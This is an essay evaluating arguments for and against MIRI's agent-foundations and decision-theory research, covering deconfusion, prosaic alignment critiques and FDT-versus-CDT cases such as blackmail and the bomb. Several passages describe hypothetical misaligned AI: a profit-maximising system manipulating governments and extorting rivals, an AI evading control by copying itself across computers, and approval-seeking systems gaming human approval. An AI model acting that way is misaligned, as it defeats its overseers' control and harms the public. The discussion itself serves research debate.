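MIRI's staff most often gave a more ambitious argument. People were once deeply confused about infinity, electromagnetism and the origin of species, and later learned to think about them clearly. Supporters of deconfusion expected the same to happen with agency and counterfactual reasoning if researchers worked on them directly, even if nobody finished a theory. A theorem or puzzle would show that a familiar concept was muddled, as Demski and Garrabrant tried to show for the idea of choosing the best act. Researchers would then replace it with a clearer concept, which would help them ask better questions about real AI systems and avoid or fix more faults. Rice and Manheim distinguish this argument from incidental utility because its supporters also hold that aligning advanced AI is hopeless while the confusion lasts.

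Clearer concepts might be useful even if no true decision theory exists. Demski wrote in 2018 that he didn't believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory "out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused even after accepting this, and he thought safety work was fairly hopeless for anyone that confused. Yudkowsky had written in 2016 that any technique people could use in a safe AI would probably have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs. He thought most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved, and that the complicated parts of the theory would not carry over to real systems. If he was right, a funder shouldn't count a theorem's impracticality against it or its difficulty in its favor.

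The argument is most likely to fail at the step from a clearer concept to a better system. In Rice's account, a theory from HRAD has to inform machine learning, which then has to produce advanced AI. Rice calls a theory precise if it is still useful two or more steps away from its subject, as theories in physics often are, and imprecise if it is useful only one step away. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain imprecise and therefore to be of little help to people building AI.

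A commenter on Rice's post disagreed with this definition, arguing that each added level of abstraction loses accuracy and that the real advantage of a precise theory is that its users can estimate how much. Economists know that the assumption of perfect rationality is false, but they have some idea how wrong it is and can build models of whole markets on it. Behavioural economics describes individuals more accurately, but nobody can measure its errors well enough to build such models on it. Being able to estimate a theory's errors seems a better test of usefulness, but a hard one for MIRI's results to meet. Logical induction, for instance, gives no way to calculate in advance how long a reasoner will take to develop good beliefs.

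Even if clearer concepts are essential, mathematics may not be the best way to get them. The researcher Richard Ngo argued that work on machine-learning systems also reduces confusion, and that cognitive science might too. According to Rice, defenders of HRAD replied that alternatives like iterated amplification don't break thinking down into small enough parts. Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal to build a capable system by repeatedly training it to imitate a person working with copies of its previous version. A commenter who sided with MIRI added that studying reasoning mathematically would probably also improve people's informal descriptions of it, because they would discover that some of their basic concepts were wrong.

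The case for deconfusion is hard to test because its supporters don't promise any particular result. In MIRI's dialogue, Beth admits that the cannonball problem may not matter, and says all anyone can do is pick a tractable problem that confuses them and hope to be less confused afterwards. One fair test would be to compare people who understand the research with equally able people who don't, and see whether the first group designs better experiments on real systems or predicts more of those systems' faults. If they did neither after ten years, a donor would have good reason to think that the research hadn't made the researchers more useful, even if they felt less confused.

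### Precise specification

The argument from precise specification promises more. Here the research is supposed to produce a theory of rationality exact enough for people to build an advanced AI from scratch and know how it reasons. The plan has four steps:

1. Theorists find an exact account of how an agent should learn, reason and choose.
2. Engineers turn it into a program that runs on affordable computers.
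3. The program is capable enough, and ready early enough, to be used in place of less understandable AI.
4. Its makers know why it acts as it does, so they can give it suitable goals and check the result.

Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents "from the ground up", though Rice and Manheim note that he didn't necessarily claim to be working towards this. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who built general AI would have to understand rationality well enough to make a rationalist from toothpicks and rubber bands. He was writing about AI in general, not about making it safe.

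Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers behind reflective oracles, explained the danger this plan was supposed to avoid by separating an AI system's reasoning into two kinds. Top-level reasoning is the part designers understand, such as a search method they wrote. It can produce subsystem reasoning, which by default they don't understand as an algorithm.

| System | Top-level reasoning | Subsystem reasoning |
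|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | Tree search, practice against itself and the training method | Whatever its neural network does to suggest moves |
| Deep Q-learning | The learning rule and random exploration | Whatever the network does to predict its future score |
| Genetic selection of programs that play video games | Scoring the programs and combining the best | Whatever the successful programs do to win |

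Taylor's main concern was consequentialist reasoning, the ability to predict what actions will lead to and plan accordingly. By her summary, MIRI argued that the first AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future will be good at such reasoning. MIRI expected that ordinary development won't put it at the top level, so it will arise in subsystems, with a more or less arbitrary goal, and lead to catastrophe. HRAD was meant to find a simple core of good reasoning and get developers to build AI around it. Taylor noted that this wouldn't solve the whole problem, since even well-understood reasoning needs the right objective.

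Soares accepted much of this summary but did not want his argument to depend on the idea that a capable AI must contain a simple core of good reasoning. He thought that people who understood good reasoning would be better able to design systems in which it happens "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He feared that people could build a highly capable system without understanding good reasoning, and would have been less worried if they had to understand it first.

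This makes the third step the most likely to fail. If developers can reach advanced AI without the theory, they may do so long before theorists finish it, and they will have little commercial reason to wait. The second step is also doubtful. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy, in which case there may be no compact theory to turn into a program.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted her summary, was most sceptical of its first premise. He thought the first decisive AI systems might plan only within limited domains, as AlphaGo plans moves in Go without a model of the physical world. He was also inclined to think that training would push a subsystem's goals towards something reasonable. Another commenter replied that systems with very different ultimate goals often behave alike during training, because nearly all of them benefit from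 the same intermediate steps, so selecting for good behaviour would do little to select for good goals.

If developers build very capable systems by training, with most of the reasoning in subsystems, that would confirm MIRI's diagnosis but make its remedy less useful, because there would be no decision rule for a designer to write. A tree search like AlphaGo's would be a different kind of counterexample. Taylor acknowledged that it deals with part of the problem of logical uncertainty without any formal theory, and that the lack of one had caused no trouble so far. If similar methods kept working as systems became more capable, and designers still understood them, the plan would be unnecessary.

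### Prediction

The argument from prediction applies however developers build AI. Theorists would find general laws of rational agency. Researchers would then use those laws to predict roughly what a particular system, perhaps a neural network that nobody understands, will do in situations too dangerous or unusual to test. Developers would change or discard any system that the theory shows to be unsafe.

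Rice and Manheim use a logical formula to express how this differs from precise specification. In the formula, P(x) means that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how advanced AI system x will act.

Precise specification: there is some x for which P(x) is true.

Prediction: P(x) is true for every x.

A theory that works for every system is much harder to find than one that works for a single system designed to be understandable. Someone might also correctly predict that a system will behave disastrously without knowing how to fix it.

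The AI safety researcher John Wentworth was working towards a theory of this kind. He compared it to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and pressure by the average behaviour of many particles. In principle, physicists could derive all its results from quantum mechanics, but in practice they couldn't predict much of interest without statistical mechanics. Similarly, everything a neural network does follows from the numbers stored in it, but there are far too many for anyone to reason about individually.

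Rice and Manheim found no researcher at MIRI who made the argument from prediction, although some critics seemed to have it in mind. The commenter who sided with MIRI doubted that such a theory would be available when people would need it most, while advanced AI was still new. A more modest version might still be worthwhile. In the philosophical paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Adam Bales observes that even some sense of what very general AI systems will be like could help people prepare for them.

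The difficult step is applying the theory to a particular machine. To predict whether a program will one-box, an observer has to know whether its goals include getting money, whether it treats the predictor's record as reliable, and whether it follows causal decision theory. The observer might also find that no consistent rule describes the program. Most of the work would then be finding out what happens inside the system, which is a different research field.

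This argument has the advantage of being testable. Theorists could write down how they expect a new system to act in unfamiliar situations, and others could compare their forecasts with those of someone who assumes it will act like the previous system. If the theorists' forecasts were no more accurate over many systems, or if systems that the theory treated as equivalent behaved very differently, the argument would be much weaker.

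### What would make the work a priority

Rice and Manheim combined the three ambitious arguments into one logical statement. HRAD is a priority if AI safety matters, research on making machine-learning systems safe is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the following is true:

- even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AI;
- researchers can find a precise theory, and developers can use it to align AI;
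- researchers can find a precise theory that predicts what any agent will do.

The last condition should also require that developers can use the predictions to make AI safer, as the condition about specification does. The three routes aren't independent, so they offer less protection against failure than they appear to. If good reasoning is inherently messy, as Christiano suspected, then specification and prediction probably both fail, leaving only deconfusion.

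Rice and Manheim observe that most people in the debate favour a portfolio of approaches. This supports funding some HRAD, but it doesn't help a funder decide how much, or whether decision theory should be part of it.

A commenter on Rice's post suggested a better way to decide which topics to fund. Suppose R1 is all the research that the AI field will have completed by the time it builds advanced AI, and R2 is the smallest amount of additional research that would make such an AI aligned. The best topics are those likely to be in R2, especially those that people can start on now, that would help with the rest of R2, and that wouldn't bring advanced AI closer. On this view, HRAD could be an overwhelming priority as one necessary part of the solution, even if it never allowed anyone to build an agent from scratch.

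This is a reasonable standard, but a defender of decision theory still has to show that the subject belongs in R2. Taylor admitted that MIRI had not clearly argued for studying good reasoning through decision theory in particular, and that other approaches were conceivable, such as working out how to train agents that learn a model of their environment. She thought the focus rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. CLR's more specific reason was that a better understanding of bargaining and commitment could prevent conflict between AI systems.

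## The objection from prosaic alignment

Many people in AI safety never asked which part of good reasoning MIRI should study, because they doubted that anyone needed a theory of good reasoning to make advanced AI safe. Their objection has five steps:

1. Developers will build advanced AI with machine learning.
2. A trained network has no component in which its makers write down a decision theory.
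3. The network can learn good-enough behaviour from people, including good-enough ways of making choices.
4. If it still makes mistakes in exotic cases like Newcomb's problem, people can correct them later, perhaps with help from better AI.
5. Decision theory is therefore off the critical path, meaning that safe AI doesn't have to wait for it.

No critic defended all five. Paul Christiano argued for the first and third, and Rohin Shah for most of the rest. Richard Ngo doubted that rationality has a precise theory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, dismissed the research in a couple of sentences in 2023.

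The first two steps alone don't make decision theory unnecessary, because a trained system could still make disastrous choices for reasons a decision theorist could have explained. The objection therefore depends mostly on how much a system can learn from people and how many of its mistakes they can correct.

### Machine learning without new ideas

In 2016 Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for artificial general intelligence that can replicate human behaviour even though its makers have discovered nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build it above 10%, and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

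He could recommend this even at a fairly low probability because he guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if advanced AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of early arrival is 30%. Early arrival then has a weight of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and later arrival 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so early arrival accounts for about 81% of the value of work done now. AI that arrives early is also much more likely to be prosaic.

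Christiano thought researchers could start before such systems existed. If the right method depended entirely on some unknown detail, they could bet on the most likely possibility. If that possibility has a 25% chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as productive. He expected that having the finished AI would also make researchers several times more efficient, but that it wouldn't lead them to understand the problem if they had no idea how to proceed without it. His argument therefore doesn't support critics who call early alignment theory premature.

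He didn't think prosaic AI would be safe by default, either. He imagined a company run by a powerful system trained with reinforcement learning to maximise profit. The company might make cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its competitors, and its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled the system's hardware and reward signal. Nobody yet had a method for getting such a system to pursue what its owners really wanted.

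MIRI also prepared for this possibility. In an agenda for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, Taylor (2016) explored eight research areas and asked for solutions that would work on systems much more capable than existing ones. Taylor considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only while the system failed to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

Some MIRI researchers still thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that nobody could be confident of this, because a claim that a problem has no solution has to rule out every possible solution. If the MIRI researchers were right, he wanted strong evidence for it, since people would then have to coordinate to avoid building such AI. The need for evidence is a good reason to work on prosaic alignment, even for someone who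 expects it to fail.

Deep learning has since settled the first step for most practical purposes. Ngo writes in *What just happened* that people are now much closer to AGI without having learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

### What theory can tell us about a trained network

In 2018 Shah explained why he wasn't going to switch to decision theory, although MIRI's account of why it mattered made sense to him. He was fairly confident that UDT and logical induction had little to do with understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Ordinary machine-learning concepts explained these systems better. He thought, less confidently, that the same would be true of the first powerful AI systems.

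A commenter replied that older theories of the same general kind, including probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory, had a great deal to do with how people built such programs. Language models provide a simple example. Developers commonly score a model's prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose only two words can follow a certain phrase, and one of them does so 70% of the time. If the model gives that word a probability of q, its average score is

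0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q)

This is highest when q is 0.7. Engineers can work out from the mathematics that training will push the network towards accurate probabilities, even though nobody writes a rule about them into it. A decision theorist might similarly hope to work out which policies a training method rewards when other agents can predict the network.

The reply shows that a theory can be useful for systems whose makers never programmed it in, but it doesn't establish that MIRI's theories would be. The commenter thought that depended on whether research on embedded agency could succeed as well as the classical theories had. Shah agreed that he would be wrong if it succeeded to that degree and its results then shaped the first powerful systems, but said this would surprise him if those systems came soon.

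Another defender asked Shah about money pumps. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, but poorer. More capable agents should be harder to exploit, so perhaps they will act more like the ideal agents in MIRI's theories. Shah accepted that advanced AI would probably have consistent preferences, and that people could more often describe it as maximising the expected value of some utility function. But he didn't think the function had to be simple, or that the AI had to choose by calculating the expected utility of every available act.

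Shah's distinction considerably weakens the money-pump argument. If a utility function can depend on every detail of the world's history, almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so an engineer can predict very little about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises one.

A commenter on Dewey's assessment of HRAD proposed a more modest use for the theory, by analogy with software in which several processes change the same data and can corrupt it or wait for one another forever. Engineers use temporal logic to state requirements precisely, for instance that any process that requests a resource will eventually get it, and then check the design against them. The logic does not cover memory use or the user interface, but it prevents a serious kind of fault. A theory of choice might likewise provide a few requirements for an AI system without describing the whole system. Checking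 a neural network against them would be harder, because engineers can read the structure of ordinary software but would have to test the network from outside or learn to interpret what happens inside it.

### Momentum or fitness

Ngo's doubt was more fundamental than Shah's. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He meant a mindset in which intelligence resembles momentum more than evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment.

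Among the ideas that seem natural to a realist, Ngo listed that an ideal decision theory exists and that contradictory preferences are very bad even when there is no clear way for them to cause harm. He was sceptical because reasoning is messy in humans and animals, and also in neural networks, the closest copy of it that anyone had built. He granted that people cope well with problems that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests some general principle. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to define.

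The comparison with fitness is less damaging to decision theory than it may appear. Biologists can't calculate fitness from an organism's anatomy, but once they know it, they have exact equations for how a gene's frequency changes. In an asexual population, if carriers of a gene leave 10% more offspring than others, a gene that 1% of the population carries will be in about 1.1% of the next generation. Decision theorists similarly take an agent's beliefs and preferences as given and work out what follows from them. Even if Ngo's 2018 view was right, researchers might still find useful theories of this conditional kind, though they would have trouble applying them to a particular AI.

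People on both sides questioned whether realism was the real issue. A later reviewer of Ngo's post wrote that even strong anti-realism about rationality would not change their view of MIRI-style research very much. That fits Demski's position, since he worked on agent foundations without believing in a single true rationality. In 2020 Ngo restated the disagreement as being about how much people can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems they are worried about. This question is clearer, and it makes the timing of the theory important, because an account of ideal agents might be accurate for some distant superintelligence and useless for the first system capable of causing a catastrophe.

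Ngo has since reversed his position and says he now endorses something very close to what he used to call rationality realism. He would treat subjects such as sociology and ethics much more like physics. More recently, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he described the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics and politics can improve technical alignment work and vice versa.

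In 2026 a commenter on *What just happened* raised something like Ngo's own old objection. The commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and that even studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant. Ngo replied that motion, life and computation might also have seemed too complicated before Newton, Darwin and Turing. Until someone finds the theory, a messy subject looks the same as one that people don't yet understand. He acknowledged that some fields have stayed messy.

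This is a good argument against being sure that no theory exists. But a funder can't use it to predict which subjects will turn out to have one, because it applies equally to everything people don't understand. Famous examples also make the odds look better than they are, since few people remember the failed searches for simple laws.

### Good-enough behaviour

The third step comes from Christiano's belief that an AI doesn't need to understand human values perfectly. *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* quotes him as saying that the right behaviour lies inside "a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors". A system that starts with a slightly wrong idea of what people want will still tend to ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them. These habits gradually lead it towards the right answer, so developers only have to start it somewhere in the crater.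 In Christiano's example, even a system with the vaguest understanding of people could guess that its user doesn't want it to kill them.

Dewey extended this reasoning to decision theory. People don't know which decision theory is correct, yet they get by with rules of thumb and sanity checks. A system that learned to reason in ways people approve of could pick these up, along with the parts of decision theory that researchers already know how to formalise. He thought such a system would cope better with unforeseen problems than a formal design, whose makers would have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they built it.

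The strongest evidence for this step is how well training with human feedback has worked. In OpenAI's tests, which Ngo cites in *What just happened*, people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times as large. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses a later dispute about whether MIRI's staff should have concluded from GPT-4's fairly good conduct that alignment was easier than they had thought. The post stresses that it doesn't accuse MIRI of having expected AI to misunderstand human values. If MIRI always expected AI to understand those values, GPT-4's grasp of them is weak evidence against MIRI's view, and the important question is whether much more capable systems will act on that understanding.

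According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models become more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but too slowly to keep up with the rising stakes.

Developers' methods also differ from the one that Christiano's theoretical case relied on. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as safe as that person. He didn't think this was true of a system trained to maximise a person's approval, because it might find ways to get approval that the person would not endorse. He also doubted that a recursive scheme as complicated as Christiano's iterated amplification would work at the first attempt. Ngo notes that the teams that trained language models on human feedback added reinforcement learning to improve performance.

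Decision theorists have another reason to doubt that learning from people is enough. People have little experience of being copied or accurately simulated, so their behaviour contains few examples of how to handle it. Suppose a company trains a purchasing agent to buy a part that is worth $100 to the company and costs the supplier $50 to make. The agent accepts any price that leaves the company a profit. The supplier gets access to the same model, privately tests offers on it, finds that it accepts $99, and asks for $99. A manager who reviewed only that offer might well approve it, because gaining $1 is better than gaining nothing.

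| Policy of the purchasing agent | Price the supplier asks | Company's gain | Supplier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything under $100 | $99 | $1 | $49 |
| Refuses anything over $60 | $60 | $40 | $10 |

The second policy is better for the company, although an agent following it would turn down a profitable deal if a supplier ever insisted on $99. A learned reasoner therefore faces predictors even if nobody wrote a decision theory into it, and approving its choices one at a time doesn't guarantee a good policy.

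But the company would probably notice its poor profits and train the agent to refuse high prices, without needing to use FDT. Human buyers also walk away from insulting offers, and the agent may have learned to do the same. Defenders of decision theory need cases in which the loss is large and the company, or humanity, gets no second attempt if they want to make it a priority on these grounds.

### Which mistakes can wait

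Christiano described his most ambitious version of correcting mistakes later in an exchange with Wei Dai. He asked Dai to consider an AI that keeps a group of people safe for 100 years while they think, and gives them control of the resources it has acquired. If they can't settle every question in that time, they can take another 100 years over the rest. The AI has to understand what it means to keep people safe and leave them in control, but it doesn't have to solve any deep philosophical problem, including which decision theory is correct.

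Dai thought the people would be hard to protect, because an AI can defend itself by copying itself, moving between computers and redesigning its software, and a group of humans can't. More importantly, the AI might have to make some decisions in less than 100 years, such as whether to merge with rival AIs or adopt new components that its makers don't know how to control. He doubted that people could foresee all such problems and solve them in advance.

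A simple rule for merging AIs can go wrong. Christiano suggested that two equally powerful AIs could create a joint agent to secure control of the future, and later toss a coin for that control. Dai replied that this could be a terrible deal for one side. Suppose there are 100 units of resources and the loser keeps one. AI A values every unit equally, while AI B's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so B values going from 1 unit to 10 as much as going from 10 to 100.

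| | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | log 50 ≈ 1.70 |
| Coin toss for 99 units or 1 | (99 + 1) ÷ 2 = 50 | (log 99 + log 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.00 |

B values the coin toss only as much as about 10 units for certain. If failed negotiations lead to the toss, A can also demand much more than half, because B is desperate to avoid it.

Christiano answered that something like a coin toss was the natural default anyway, because an AI that doesn't mind risk can keep making dangerous bets until it has either lost everything or become strong enough to win a war. He also did not intend to program one bargaining rule into an AI. He thought many strategies were plausible at people's current level of understanding, and that Dai hadn't shown that an AI using them would be at a serious disadvantage.

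Neither of them estimated how much an AI would lose by bargaining badly. But Dai was right that some errors can't be undone. If an AI has bound itself to a bad agreement or lost its resources to a rival, retraining it doesn't cancel the agreement or recover the resources. This supports early work on bargaining, commitment and changes an AI makes to itself. It is a much weaker reason to work on problems such as counterfactual mugging, unless theorists need to solve those first.

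The two sides also disagreed about what counts as success. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that, in his view, MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create unaligned AI. Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them. By that standard, people can pass an unsolved philosophical problem on to their successors, as earlier generations did. He also saw several "saving throws", or ways things could still turn out well after something went badly. He thought people should start out doubting that any particular problem would reduce the expected value of the future by as much as 10%.

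Shah had a similar plan for the theory itself. He expected the first powerful AI systems to be not much more capable than people, so he thought direct work on machine-learning methods would be enough to make them safe. Those systems could then help people solve the problems of agent foundations before anyone built something far more capable. He suspected this was his main disagreement with MIRI. His plan requires AI systems to be good at philosophy while they are still weak enough to control, which Yudkowsky had doubted since at least 2012. It also requires developers to stop and wait for the results.

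Even if early systems fail in visible ways, their failures may not lead anyone to the missing theory. Dewey acknowledged that informative failures might be too rare, come too late or have no clear connection to HRAD. By 2026 AI agents had carried out hacking attacks on their own, which was early enough for people to notice that something was wrong, but a developer looking at such an attack would have no obvious reason to study counterfactuals.

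### Whether safe AI has to wait for the theory

Shah's remaining objection was about time. For MIRI's approach to work, a precise theory of ideal reasoning has to exist, and researchers have to find it, understand it in depth and use it to improve machine learning, all before other methods produce powerful AI. As an illustration, if each of these four conditions had an even chance given the ones before it, the plan would have a 1/16 chance of working, or about 6%. Someone can therefore take every step of the plan seriously and still think it is unlikely to work.

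Shah shared Soares's worry that developers could build powerful AI without understanding good reasoning and cause a catastrophe. MIRI's researchers concluded that they should try to develop that understanding directly. Shah found it plausible that people would need it to align systems much more powerful than themselves, but also plausible that they would not. He chose to work on machine learning instead, partly because he was better suited to it.

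Aschenbrenner was blunter, writing in 2023 that he was very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory would solve alignment, because he considered alignment a machine-learning problem. Nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and intuition, and he expected the same of alignment. His scepticism extended to Christiano's newer research, which he described as an attempt to solve alignment with overly elaborate mathematical proofs. But he also called it embarrassing that the best available plan was to improve existing training methods step by step and hope that AI systems could help with the rest.

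A commenter pointed out that his post could easily give readers the impression that MIRI expected to apply decision theory to deep-learning systems. In a 2019 talk, Christiano had described MIRI's aim as advancing a different, more understandable kind of AI. This makes MIRI's original plan more reasonable, but the plan still fails because developers went on to build deep-learning systems instead.

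Aschenbrenner also said that slow progress was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable, because the effort so far wouldn't have been enough to build even GPT-4. He cited an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. Defenders of decision theory could make the same argument, since far fewer people worked on it than on alignment as a whole.

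In *What just happened*, Ngo now argues that MIRI and Christiano both treated an understanding of intelligence as valuable mainly for building aligned AI from scratch. He wants to use it to align neural networks that developers would otherwise build without understanding them, a possibility he thinks both overlooked. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote in general, because it alone consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. He counts Yudkowsky's and Dai's work on decision theory among the early community's deep insights, but concedes that nobody has yet built on it in ways that make its depth obvious.

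Others who know the work well disagree with him. One commenter, whom the paper on FairBot credits with its main result, wrote in response to *What just happened* that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI systems now in development. This commenter still loves the subject as mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to judge whether it deserves money. Another wrote that events had "resoundingly vindicated" the outlook of Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had gone on to lead the AI company Anthropic. Ngo agreed that events had vindicated the prediction that people could build AGI without new ideas, but did not accept that they had vindicated prosaic alignment as a research strategy. He thought it bizarre to praise the progress of technical safety work so soon after the hacking incidents.

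Ngo is right to separate the two. Deep learning's success settled how developers build capable AI and removed most of the reason to write a decision theory for them to implement. It left open whether concepts of agency can help people understand the systems that training produces. The commenter who praised Christiano and Amodei named some theoretical work that seemed promising, including mathematical theories of learning and attempts to define an agent with causal diagrams. Ngo pointed out that none of it required hands-on work with language models, and he counted at least two of the examples as agent foundations. The commenter acknowledged that none of it was ready for use in real systems.

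Commenters discussed the history of the steam engine as a guide to when such theory becomes useful. One observed that the engine preceded thermodynamics by more than a century and gave scientists something to measure. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine relied on Joseph Black's research on heat, but that Black was more of an experimenter than a theorist in today's sense. In both accounts, the theory developed alongside working machines, which favours theorists who study trained systems over those who study only ideal agents.

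In 2017, Dewey proposed that researchers start by using HRAD to work out how a system like AlphaGo could fail, since AlphaGo in effect reasons under logical uncertainty. If they could predict faults that ordinary testing had missed, Shah's claim that MIRI's theories have little to do with such systems would be much harder to defend.

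## Whether academic philosophy already does this work

Even a funder who thinks decision theory could make AI safer shouldn't pay for work that universities already do. The 2010 LessWrong commenter expected academics to take up the institute's decision theory if it looked tractable. Philosophy departments already employed decision theorists, and if those theorists were working on the same questions, the subject was much less neglected than it appeared from the small number of researchers at MIRI.

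Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969. A paper by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price in the PhilSci Archive discusses the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, the objection that two-boxers shouldn't end up poorer if they are the rational ones. MIRI's main complaint about causal decision theory was much the same.

Several academics had also proposed theories that resemble MIRI's. In 1986 David Gauthier held that a disposition to choose is rational if an agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. Edward McClennen argued in 1990 for carrying out a good plan even when one of its steps would now leave the agent worse off. In 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed "cohesive" decision theory, under which agents should, roughly, do what they would have bound themselves to do. A forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), calls Meacham's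 theory the closest academic relative of FDT and finds that the two seem to recommend the same acts, apart from differences over counterfactuals. Its author admits not having fully read the academic papers. Academic papers also usually go through peer review, which a LessWrong post doesn't have to pass.

Most academic work, however, has a different focus. Schwarz writes on his blog that standard decision theory studies one-shot decisions, in which an agent faces a single choice. Philosophers usually ask whether a particular act by a person would be rational. Someone building an AI has to choose an algorithm that will make many decisions with limited time and memory, perhaps alongside copies of itself and rivals that have read its code. Knowing whether one act is rational may not be enough to decide which algorithm to choose.

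The reception of FDT is a reasonable test, because MIRI wrote the theory up for philosophers and some of them responded in public. They found technical faults in the theory and suggested repairs, which they should have been able to do if they were already working on the same problem. But they also judged FDT by a standard that its supporters rejected, as they would tend to do if they were working on a different problem.

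### The one-dollar blackmailer

Schwarz refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already gone through one round of revisions. He published much of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory had trouble gaining support among academics.

One of Schwarz's main examples concerns blackmail. A woman has a secret that would ruin her, and a blackmailer offers to keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the woman knows she will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT she refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed.

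Some invented numbers show what they disagree about. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay but is wrong about one person in ten million.

| Policy | Average loss before anyone knows who will be blackmailed | Loss once the threat has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | about $1 | $1 |
| Refuse | $0.10 | $1,000,000 |

An FDT agent uses the middle column and a CDT agent uses the last one. The FDT agent's refusal depends on the blackmailer's accuracy. If the blackmailer were wrong about one person in 100,000, refusing would cost $10 on average, so an FDT agent would pay too.

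Schwarz acknowledged that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also accepted that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average. But he preferred to test a theory by its results over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. CDT usually does better by that test because it recommends whatever is best once the threat has arrived.

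A LessWrong user replied that the victim can't assume she is real, because she might be a hypothetical version of herself whose refusal prevents the real one from being blackmailed. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He saw what the user probably meant but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

Schwarz used another case to argue that FDT agents don't always do better even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might well not exist, so under FDT he has children and is miserable. One commenter objected that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor certainly followed FDT, because the first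 in the line would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that he hadn't assumed certainty in any of his examples.

### The bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying it had predicted she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation.

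Under FDT she takes the left box. Even if she would give a trillion dollars to avoid this death, a policy of going left costs her on average only

$10¹² × 10⁻²⁴ = $10⁻¹²

A policy of going right costs her $100 almost every time. MacAskill thought the recommendation to go left was worse than anything CDT or EDT had been accused of. It violates a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one.

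Abram Demski of MIRI defended going left using UDT's standard, which judges a policy by its expected utility before the agent has observed anything. He compared an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then says it was irrational to bet. He also thought a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, so that theorists can count the cases in which the policy works.

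MacAskill objected that, under this standard, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus would still have to choose avocado. Demski replied that the best policy from the start is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer, so she would choose hummus. In ordinary cases, his standard leads to the same choice as using the latest information. The two differ in cases like the bomb, where the policy affects which situations the agent is likely to face.

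A member of MIRI's staff used a bet to argue against Guaranteed Payoffs. A good predictor offers to toss a fair coin and pay $2 if you win, while you pay $1 if you lose. The predictor will honour the bet only if it predicts that you would pay after losing. Someone who follows MacAskill's principle would keep the dollar, so the predictor never pays her and she averages $0. Someone who would pay averages

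0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

Another commenter noticed that MacAskill hadn't specified what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb in the left box, the real agent's reaction to a bomb doesn't affect the prediction, and under UDT she takes the right box. The 2026 forum post removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. Its author reports that the debate is at an impasse.

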